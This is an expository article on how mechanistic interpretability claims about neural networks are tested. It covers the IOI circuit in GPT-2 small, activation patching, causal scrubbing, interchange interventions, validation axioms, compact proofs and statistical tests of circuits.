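# Hypothesis testing and negative results in mechanistic interpretability

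## What a mechanistic claim says and what counts as evidence for it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network but not the method the trained network ends up using, and they cannot simply read that method off the network's numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three steps, which are breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. The paper treats each description as a hypothesis that could be wrong, so researchers have to try to disprove it.

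A mechanistic claim is a causal claim that particular internal parts of a network produce a behaviour in a particular way. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that many researchers apply "mechanistic" to any inspection of a model's internals, causal or not. This looser usage probably causes some of the confusion over evidence.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The vector after any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual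 stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it.

Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. For the current token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, then adds the weighted sum of their transformed vectors to the current token's vector. Researchers say that a head "attends" to a token when it puts a large weight on it. Leaving out a normalisation step, one layer turns a vector h into h′ + MLP(h′), where h′ = h + Attn(h). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, change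 with every input, while the weights learned in training stay fixed.

Explaining such a network neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a neuron, which is a single coordinate of an activation vector, can respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping, almost perpendicular directions. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the processing that the activations represent, often as a direction.

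The standard tool for finding features without naming them in advance is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network. It encodes an activation h as a list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and rebuilds it as ĥ = b + Dz, where b is a constant vector and the columns of D form a large learned dictionary of directions. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty that keeps z sparse. This objective does not test whether the dictionary entries match anything the model itself uses, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) stresses after surveying 138 SAE studies.

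A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to some researcher, carries out one behaviour.

### Observing and intervening

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict some property from activations. Probing only reads the activations, whereas ablation and activation patching change them.

Ablating a component means overwriting its output with zeros or, in mean ablation, with its average over some set of inputs. Many researchers prefer the mean because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may depend on the average. Activation patching is more selective because it traces only the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt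 and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite a single component's activation with the saved value, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for every component of interest. Both prompts are English sentences about landmarks, so the experiment will not pick out components that deal with English or with landmarks in general.

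The direction of copying matters too. Researchers usually call a prompt clean if the behaviour occurs on it and corrupted if it does not. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether those activations are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations they replace. Suppose component C works only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone then has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone removes the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, corrupting A alone has no effect, but restoring A alone brings the behaviour back. A component can therefore be important and still show no effect in a single experiment.

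### The indirect object identification circuit

Probably the most tested claim in the field comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small is now outdated, but researchers still try out new methods on the task, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), because the answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and they can compare their results with earlier findings.

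Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only chosen routes from one component to another. They identified 26 heads in seven groups, which they say carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

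| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copied information to signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, pass the signal on and steer the name movers away from "John" |
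| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Do the copying if the name movers are missing |

The evidence for these roles is uneven. It is good for the name movers. Pushing a name's vector through the weights of one of these heads put that name among the top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The evidence is less complete for the duplicate token and induction heads, for which the team listed checks it had not had time to run. Ablating all three name movers at once unexpectedly lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over.

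They proposed three criteria for judging the circuit as a whole. F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit C is mean-ablated, using averages from sentences with three unrelated names. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model.

A circuit C is faithful to a model M if F(C) is close to F(M). Here F(M) was 3.56 and F(C) was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance.

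Completeness requires that removing any subset K of the circuit from both the circuit and the model leaves their scores close, so F(C without K) should be near F(M without K). This matters because if a model runs two copies of a mechanism in parallel, one copy alone can look perfectly faithful while the explanation misses the other. Trying every subset was impractical, so the team tested random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search to make the gap large. The first two gave small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the effect under study.

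Minimality requires that removing each head have an effect once some set of other heads, chosen for that head, has been removed. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1 percent of the original logit difference, but some only barely. For two of the backup heads, the score moved only from 0.45 to 0.41.

The team also scored a cruder circuit of 13 heads, whose faithfulness gap of 0.1 was smaller than the full circuit's. Faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer the 26-head explanation, but the random and group knockouts showed that the cruder circuit was missing something. Both circuits failed the greedy search test, and Wang and colleagues wrote that the full circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests". They also left all the MLPs running. With every MLP after the first ablated, the logit difference falls to −1.1 and the wrong name gets the higher logit, so the 87 percent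 describes 26 heads plus all the MLPs. Later researchers have put the circuit through formal statistical tests and re-measured it under other analysis choices.

### Four claims that sound alike

Sentences like "the model tracks the repeated name here" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

It may mean that the property is decodable. If a probe can predict the repeated name from activations at the last token, then the information is present there. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on examples it was not trained on, compared with a baseline. The baseline matters because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recall, many probing methods in badly designed experiments appeared to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones. Even an excellent probe does not show that the model uses the property, and Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats this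 as a central difficulty. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about refusals of harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, since something earlier in the network could affect both the layer's activations and the refusal.

A stronger reading is that some component affects the output, which takes an intervention and a control to show. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of performance with the component ablated to performance without ablation, and recommends comparing it with the score for the same number of random components. By that formula, the three IOI name movers together score about 0.05 even though they do most of the copying in the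 intact model, so a low score does not show that a component does nothing in the intact model.

High scores can also mislead. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted sentence in which an expert names a wrong option, and asked whether a model's later explanation of its answer draws on that cue. In one model, he found a direction that recovered the cue's identity with an R² of 0.95, and editing activations along it changed the output more than any other edit in the study. But a direction he fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of that effect, so most of the effect was not specific to the cue.

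To test the claim that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers ablate everything else. Barez and colleagues' sufficiency score is performance with only the circuit active divided by the full model's performance, which gives 0.87 for IOI. Sufficiency is always relative to the prompts, the values that replace the ablated parts, and whatever stays active, which for IOI includes the MLPs. A sufficient circuit also need not be the only one, as the 13-head circuit shows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore asks for a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

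The most ambitious claim is that the network runs a particular algorithm. A list of important parts cannot establish this, however good its scores. Researchers also have to say what quantity passes between the parts, change it, and predict the result. Wang and colleagues did some of this, and their results are much better evidence for an algorithm than the 87 percent. They suspected that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals about "John", one for the position of its first occurrence and one for the name itself. To test this, they patched in activations from sentences where one or both signals were reversed or scrambled. The logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where +1 stands for an intact signal, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for a scrambled name. Reversing both signals lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, and the model chose "John".

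They also used the algorithm to build sentences that should make the model fail, by adding a remark such as "Mary had a good day" so that both names occur twice. The model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, against 0.4 percent when the extra remark was about John. The prediction succeeded, but the model still chose the right name 77 percent of the time, even though an algorithm that discards every repeated name would have no name left to output. The three-step description is therefore at best a partial account of what GPT-2 small does, and Wang and colleagues said that they did not fully understand these cases.

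Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification." A score measures what happened under an intervention. Inferring a mechanism from it requires further assumptions, for instance that the patch did not activate a dormant parallel route and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu want authors to state such assumptions and test at least one.

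### Chance, and the order of the work

These scores are averages over a sample of prompts, and another sample would give slightly different ones. Statistical tests account for this variation. Each test has a null hypothesis, the statement that researchers try to reject, such as "ablating this head leaves the average logit difference unchanged." The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers often reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size.

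An invented example shows how these interact. Suppose that 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affect the logit difference, all equally, and the other 134 do nothing. A researcher tests every head at 0.05, with enough prompts for 80 percent power. She should expect 8 true discoveries and 134 × 0.05 = 6.7 false ones, so nearly half the heads she identifies as important would be false positives. This is the problem of multiple comparisons. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00035. This nearly eliminates false discoveries, but it also reduces power to roughly 22 percent (for an ordinary two-sided test), so she should now expect to find only about two of the ten real heads. She can't conclude that the other eight are unimportant, because the test had too little power to detect them reliably.

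She can do better by keeping the fifteen or so heads that passed the lenient first test and retesting them on fresh prompts, with four times as many prompts per head and a significance threshold of 0.05 ÷ 15. Power for the real ones is then above 99 percent, and the chance that any of the false ones passes is about 2 percent.

Templates make it easy to generate so many prompts that a test will reject the null hypothesis of no effect for almost any head, since few, if any, components of a network have exactly zero influence. It is more useful to test the null hypothesis that a head's effect is no larger than a stated size, or no larger than that of a random head.

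The lenient first pass is exploratory and searches for hypotheses. The second is confirmatory, so researchers fix the hypotheses, the data and the decision rule before they see the results. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar distinction for patching. Exploration sweeps over components one at a time with narrowly varied prompts, while confirmation corrupts everything outside the proposed circuit at once, on prompts that vary everything the hypothesis mentions. Eftekharizadeh used a stricter version, splitting his questions into a development set for building the methods, a selection set for settling the remaining choices, and a test set that he analysed once. He also decided beforehand that a failure would mean "not established" for the pathway he had tested, and would not show that the model makes no use of the cue.

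By that standard, most of the IOI study was exploratory. Wang and colleagues used sentences from the same templates to trace the circuit and to score it, and they chose the eight backup heads with a 2 percent cutoff that they called arbitrary. The closest they came to confirmation was testing heads on sequences of random tokens, which they had not used to find them. The two previous token heads had the highest scores in the model for attending to the preceding token. Two of the three duplicate token heads also behaved as their label implies, but the third did not.

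## Writing an explanation as a hypothesis that can fail

The three-step IOI algorithm gives no answer when both names occur twice, but GPT-2 small usually chose the right name anyway. Whether this refutes the algorithm depends on which sentences it is meant to cover and how many errors it is allowed, and Wang and colleagues specified neither in their plain-English description.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that researchers relied too heavily on intuition, for example when highlighting the "important" parts of an input or describing what a single neuron seemed to mean. They thought this had already caused some illusory progress, and they asked for hypotheses that an experiment could show to be false. The claim "this layer helps the model match brackets" is compatible with almost any result. A much more falsifiable claim is "swapping this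 head's output between any two strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets leaves the model's error unchanged", which anyone with the model can check.

### Causal scrubbing

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the researcher writes the explanation as a graph. An algorithm then works out which such swaps should be harmless if the explanation is right, makes as many as it can at once, and measures how much the model's performance drops.

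A hypothesis has three parts, (G, I, c). G is the network's computational graph, in which each node is a calculation and each arrow carries a result from one node to another. I is a smaller graph whose steps a person can understand. The correspondence c pairs each node of I with a different node of G, and every arrow in I must have a matching arrow in G. Under the hypothesis, any unpaired node of G is irrelevant to the behaviour.

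Redwood's example is a network that takes three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines the answers, and node C does nothing useful. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one can therefore replace its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input at all. The full procedure applies both kinds of replacement throughout the network:

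1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and note its correct answer.
2. Start at the output node. For each node that feeds into it and has a partner in I, draw a new input at random from those that give the partner the same value as the reference input does.
3. For all the nodes that feed into it and have no partner, draw one random input and take their activations from that.
4. Treat each input drawn in step 2 as the new reference for its node, and repeat until the procedure reaches the network's inputs.
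5. Compute the output from this patchwork and score it against the answer noted in step 1.

Researchers who write that part of a network doesn't matter usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that they could delete it without consequence. Redwood Research therefore preferred resampling to zero or mean ablation. Resampling replaces the part's activation with one from a random input, which keeps its normal range and variation but breaks its connection to the current input. A zero or an average removes the variation too, and may be a value that the rest of the network never normally receives.

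The score compares losses, where the loss is an average penalty for bad predictions. The formula, which *Interpretability As A Science* writes out in an equivalent form, is

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) ÷ (L_baseline − L_model) × 100%

L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_scrubbed is the loss of the patchwork, and L_baseline is the loss when the hypothesis explains nothing. The result can fall below zero or exceed 100 percent, so it isn't really a fraction. The trivial hypothesis that everything in the network matters permits no harmful swaps and always gets 100 percent, so a score is informative only if we also know how detailed the hypothesis is.

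### Brackets and repeated words

Redwood's researchers first tried the method on a three-layer transformer they had already studied by hand. It classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has as many opening brackets as closing ones and never closes a bracket that it has not opened. The model has an accuracy of 99.99 percent and a loss of 0.0003, compared with a baseline loss of 4.30 when the labels are shuffled. The researchers hypothesised that two heads check the count and a third checks the nesting.

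This version recovered 88 percent of the loss, but it was wrong because the counting heads reject any string that starts with a closing bracket, even if the counts are equal. Adding that condition raised the score to 93 percent. The researchers noted that the 88 percent score would not have led them to look for a mistake.

They then added claims about how the heads obtain their information. The score was 88 percent with a detailed account of the counting heads, 84 percent with a detailed account of the nesting head, and 72 percent with both. Testing the combined hypothesis could mix activations from as many as 51 different inputs in one run. Accuracy under that hypothesis was 82 percent, compared with 61 percent for shuffled labels, so it recovered only about 54 percent of the gap to perfect accuracy. It is hard to tell from either the 72 or the 54 percent figure how well anyone understands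 the network.

The induction-head study is the better example of a hypothesis failing. Induction heads continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has appeared before, and the model splits it into "D", "urs" and "ley", then at the next "urs" an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. It then copies a value vector from the tokens that match. In the standard account, the query and the value depend only on the tokens themselves, while the key comes from a previous-token head in the first layer, which has marked "ley" as the token that follows "urs".

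In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team tested this account on a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs, using text where induction tends to help. The model's loss was 0.160. Feeding unrelated text to the two induction heads raised it to 0.213, which the team used as the baseline. The table gives the percentage of that 0.053 gap recovered when they scrubbed the query, key and value paths separately and then together.

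| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Add what all first-layer heads contribute on average from the current or previous token | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
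| Also separate typical from atypical contexts for the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The standard account looks passable when one tests only the keys or the values, but poor when one tests all three paths together. The team refined it by examining what the model was doing. For example, some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current word, which is equivalent to attending to the word itself but looks like noise if one scrambles the attention pattern. The team deliberately went from 91 percent to 86 because the 91 percent depended on leaving four heads unexplained. They used each score to choose the next change, so the final 89 percent is an exploratory result.

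A few months later, a co-author commented on the main post that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret scores like 89 percent. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation at 95 percent, but could not say whether a lower score meant "mostly right" or "useless". In another comment, co-author Buck Shlegeris called negative results about interpretability the project's core contribution, and said they had led the team to abandon the field. He now thinks researchers should judge work on model internals by whether it helps with some practical task. A reply pointed out that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on toy models, including one that does modular addition (addition on a clock face). They could both be right, since Shlegeris is pessimistic about models that are not toys.

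*Interpretability As A Science* attributes this problem to the lack of a reference point. We can't tell whether 89 percent is high without knowing what other functions or other parts of the network would score on the same test. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* builds formal tests around such comparisons.

### False hypotheses that pass

A low causal scrubbing score shows that a hypothesis has left out something that matters. A high score is weaker evidence that the hypothesis is right, because badly wrong hypotheses can also score well.

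The bracket study includes the mildest case. If two properties nearly always occur together in the dataset, the algorithm allows nearly the same swaps for both, and a researcher can mistake a detector of one for a detector of the other. The algorithm also cannot test a swap when the dataset has no suitable example to swap in.

Leaving a harmful part of the network out of a hypothesis can also inflate the score. Suppose a model uses a rule of thumb and has another circuit, like the negative name mover heads in IOI, that suppresses the rule when it might mislead. On data where the rule always works, the second circuit only hurts performance. If the hypothesis leaves that circuit out, scrubbing scrambles it and the model improves, which can offset losses elsewhere. Independent resampling can have a similar effect, because two sources of noise that tend to push in the same direction partly cancel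 when they are drawn from different inputs. In the bracket study, adding detail to one account of the nesting head raised the score from 77 to 84 percent, although more detail means more swaps and should normally lower it. The researchers concluded that the gain was unjustified.

In an extreme case that Redwood's researchers invented, a model is asked to guess the last bit of a scrambled number. In easy mode, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" always gets 0. A model that can't unscramble the number should guess in easy mode and decline in hard mode, for an average of 0.25 points if the modes are equally common. Under the false hypothesis that the model outputs the correct answer in hard mode, causal scrubbing may replace a hard question whose answer is 1 with any input on which the output should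 be 1. Half of these inputs are easy questions on which the model guessed 1. The scrubbed model therefore answers half the hard questions, always correctly, and its average rises to about 2.6 points.

A score that far above the original is obviously suspicious, but a smaller gain of the same kind could hide a real failure. The researchers proposed letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. If some addition changes the score a lot, the hypothesis left out something important. They did not know how to combine two hypotheses whose graphs have incompatible shapes, and they doubted that any efficient test could reject every false explanation.

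The algorithm's running time can also grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, because it visits a node once for every path to the output. If a head represents a continuous quantity, it would help to swap inputs on which that quantity is nearly equal, but the basic version requires exact matches.

### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing checks that a model's output stays the same when it should, while causal abstraction checks that it changes in the right way. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Geiger and co-workers developed the theory of causal abstraction in 2021 and 2022 from earlier proposals by Beckers and Halpern, and applied it to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

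The researcher writes a high-level causal model, a small program whose variables she can set by hand, and aligns each variable with part of the network. In an interchange intervention, she runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and patches the aligned part's activation from the source run into the base run. She then makes the same substitution in the high-level model, and its output is an exact prediction of the network's new output. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction.

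Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hidden unit computes h₁ = a + c, another computes h₂ = b, and the output is h₁ + h₂. A researcher wrongly guesses that h₁ holds a + b. Her high-level model computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c, and she aligns S with h₁. On every ordinary input, her model gives the same output as the network, because both compute a + b + c.

She takes (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In her model, S becomes 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the base's c gives 12. In the network, h₁ becomes 4 + 6 = 10, and adding the base's b also gives 12. The match supports her hypothesis, even though it is false. She tries again with (4, 7, 5) as the source. Her model now gives 11 + 3 = 14, but the network gives 9 + 2 = 11, which refutes her hypothesis.

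The outputs agree only when b − c is the same in the base and the source. With random digits from 0 to 9, that happens for 6.7 percent of pairs, so her hypothesis has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 0.067, while the correct one scores 1. But if c were always b + 1 in her test set, as it is in (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the false hypothesis would also score 1. Causal scrubbing depends on the data in the same way. It would copy over h₁ from an input with the same a + b as the base, such as (2, 1, 9). If her hypothesis were correct, the output would stay at 6, but it would actually be 13.

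Researchers also have to propose the alignment, so a low score may mean that the algorithm is wrong, or only that its variables are represented elsewhere in the network. The Stanford AI Lab page calls this a clear limitation of the early work. Researchers can instead train a function to find the alignment, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that a flexible enough alignment can fit even a random network.

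### Four axioms

Interchange-intervention accuracy depends only on final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) wanted to check the intermediate steps directly, so in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* they borrowed a method from abstract interpretation, which analyses computer programs by replacing exact values with simpler descriptions.

They split the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. For each step i, an abstraction function αᵢ translates the network's activations into the terms of the explanation, much as a probe does, and a concretisation function γᵢ translates back. Each of their four axioms tests either a single step or everything up to that step, and compares either the intermediate values or the network's final output.

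| | One step of the explanation | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values match, after translation by α | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Final output survives when the explanation's result replaces the network's, by way of γ | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

An axiom holds with error rate ε if the equality is true for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs from a stated distribution. Component equivalence, for instance, requires that

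αᵢ(activations after step i) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(activations after step i − 1))

where hᵢ is the explanation's own version of step i. In the adding example, if α simply reads h₁, then the input (1, 2, 3) gives 4 where the explanation gives 3. That is a violation on the very input for which the first interchange intervention looked fine.

Testing the steps one at a time isn't enough, because errors accumulate. If each of twenty steps goes wrong on 1 percent of inputs, the steps together could go wrong on as many as 20 percent. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and co-workers' 2023 analysis of a modular-addition model gave evidence about single steps but none about the accumulated error.

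Researchers can check the axioms easily by running the test on fresh inputs, which need no labels, counting the violations, and computing a confidence interval for ε. With no violations in 1,000 random inputs, the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to about 0.4 percent. This statistical guarantee covers only the distribution the inputs were drawn from, and it doesn't rule out violations on unusual inputs. Any explanation satisfies the axioms for a large enough ε, so the value of ε matters more than whether the explanation passes. Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

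Most of the work is in producing an explanation to check. The researcher has to explain every step using discrete values, and build a new α and γ for each network. Palumbo and colleagues did this for the modular-addition model and for a two-layer transformer that decides whether logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. That transformer is right 99.76 percent of the time. Its first layer appears to parse the clauses, and its second to try out possible assignments of true and false. Five variables allow only 32 such assignments. Attention patterns were not enough to describe the second layer, so they had to fit decision trees. These are useful test cases, but they are far from an explanation of a language model, for which nobody has a complete list of steps to translate.

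### Compact proofs

The strictest standard requires a proof instead of tests on sampled inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove statements of the form "this network's accuracy over all inputs is at least b". One can always prove the exact accuracy by running the network on every possible input. An explanation should make a shorter proof possible by showing that many inputs don't need to be checked separately. A proof is better if it takes less computation and if b is closer to the true accuracy.

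The proof sets whatever the explanation leaves out to the worst values it could take, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Causal scrubbing substitutes a random draw instead, so effects can cancel by chance and make a bad hypothesis look good. Under pessimal ablation, a bad hypothesis can only weaken the bound, which is valid for any network whether or not the explanation is true.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, no MLP and a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Average accuracy was 99.92 percent. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to.

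There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. One of the shorter proofs uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on every simplified sequence made from an input's largest number, its last number and at most one of its others, it must also be right on that input. This reduces the number of cases from 64⁴ to the order of 64³. Reducing it further requires using more of the explanation, such as the claim that attention to a number hardly depends on which number comes last.

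| Proof | Approximate operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Simplified sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Fuller use of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The averaging trick uses an understanding of the network to prove a tighter bound. Suppose one needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can vary only two of the variables at a time. Minimising f and g separately gives a valid but loose lower bound, because y may take different values in the two halves. If g barely depends on z, one can add its average over z to f and minimise the two with the same y, leaving only a small remainder to bound separately. Knowing which parts of the network barely vary roughly doubled the accuracy that could be proved, with about the same amount of computation.

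The bound is therefore an indirect test of the explanation. The tightest bound in the table comes from a proof that uses no explanation, so a tight bound supports an explanation only if the proof is also short. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same kind, those that approximated attention by a single direction gave tighter bounds on networks where that approximation was more accurate. For the clearest group of proofs, the fit had an R² of 0.41, which is suggestive but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

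The main obstacle is noise that the explanation does not cover. In these networks, one direction accounts for nearly all of the attention calculation and is about 600 times as strong as the next. Yet when Gross and colleagues approximated each of the underlying matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound became worthless. The errors don't combine that way in the real network, but nobody had a short argument for why. The researchers suspect that often no such argument exists, and suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases.

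That would give up some of what makes a proof attractive, but it might still be worthwhile because worst-case bounds get harder to keep tight with every layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the key bottleneck is having to write a proof by hand for each model and task. It outlines how to build one "in principle" from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers. The construction multiplies the error bound from one layer by the next layer's Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which that layer can stretch the difference between two inputs), then adds the next layer's own error. If that constant were 2 at each of 12 layers, an error at the start could grow 4,096-fold.

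Other work has extended the idea in narrower ways. Gross and colleagues left out MLPs, and earlier accounts of modular addition had described the MLP only by listing its output for every input, which compresses nothing. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) instead explains the MLP as carrying out numerical integration. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a finding about one input and tries to prove that it holds for all inputs within a set distance. One of its theorems caps the uncertainty in each coordinate after a normalisation step at 2|γ|√(d − 1), where d is the length of the vector and γ here is a learned scaling weight. The cap holds for networks of any depth, so the bounds cannot grow without limit. But the cap equals the full range of a normalised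 coordinate, about 55 times |γ| in a model the size of GPT-2 small, so a bound that reaches it gives no information about the input.

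## Statistical tests of whether a circuit is special

A faithfulness score, such as the 87 percent for IOI, is hard to judge without something to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) devised five statistical tests to address this problem and applied them to six published circuits.

They define a circuit C as a set of edges that connect the input to the output in the model's computational graph, whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. To run C alone, they replace the values on all other edges with zeros or with values from a corrupted prompt (in IOI, the same sentence with different names). To knock C out, they replace the values on C's edges and leave the rest of the model running. A score s, such as the logit difference, measures performance on each prompt.

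### Three tests of an ideal circuit

An ideal circuit would do the task as well as the whole model, contain everything the model uses for the task, and have no unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues designed a test for each property.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the model prompt by prompt. The null hypothesis is that each is about equally likely to beat the other:

|P(s(C) > s(M)) − ½| < ε

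With ε = 0.1, the circuit should win on between 40 and 60 percent of prompts. The test statistic is the distance between ½ and the observed share of wins. The p-value comes from a binomial distribution with a win probability of 0.6, the edge of the tolerated range. The test ignores the size of each win or loss, so a circuit that falls slightly short on every prompt fails, while one that overshoots by a large margin on half the prompts and undershoots on the rest can pass.

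The null hypothesis of the independence test is that the model's score with C knocked out is statistically independent of the intact model's score on the same prompt. If C performs the whole task, the rest of the model should do no better on prompts where the intact model does well. The test statistic is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which detects nonlinear as well as linear relationships. To get a p-value, the researchers shuffle the intact model's scores among the prompts many times and count how often the shuffled HSIC exceeds the real one. The test is very demanding. If GPT-2 small favours common names in any sentence, that preference could raise both scores on the same prompts and cause the IOI circuit to fail, even though the preference has little to do with finding the indirect object.

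The minimality test checks whether a circuit has unnecessary edges. Let δ(e, C) be the average absolute change in score when edge e is removed from circuit C. Shi and colleagues compare this change with the effect of removing edges that should be useless. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the change in score. They repeat this 10,000 times for the circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 times for the others. The null hypothesis is that δ(e, C) is larger than more than 90 percent of the recorded changes. If the null is rejected, e is deemed unnecessary, and a circuit with any unnecessary edge fails the test.

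With a Bonferroni correction for testing all m edges, the significance threshold is 0.05 ÷ m, or about 0.00005 for the 963 edges of the IOI circuit. The correction makes it harder to call an edge unnecessary, which helps a circuit pass. But chance has little effect over 10,000 comparisons, so an IOI edge still has to beat roughly 89 percent of the random edges.

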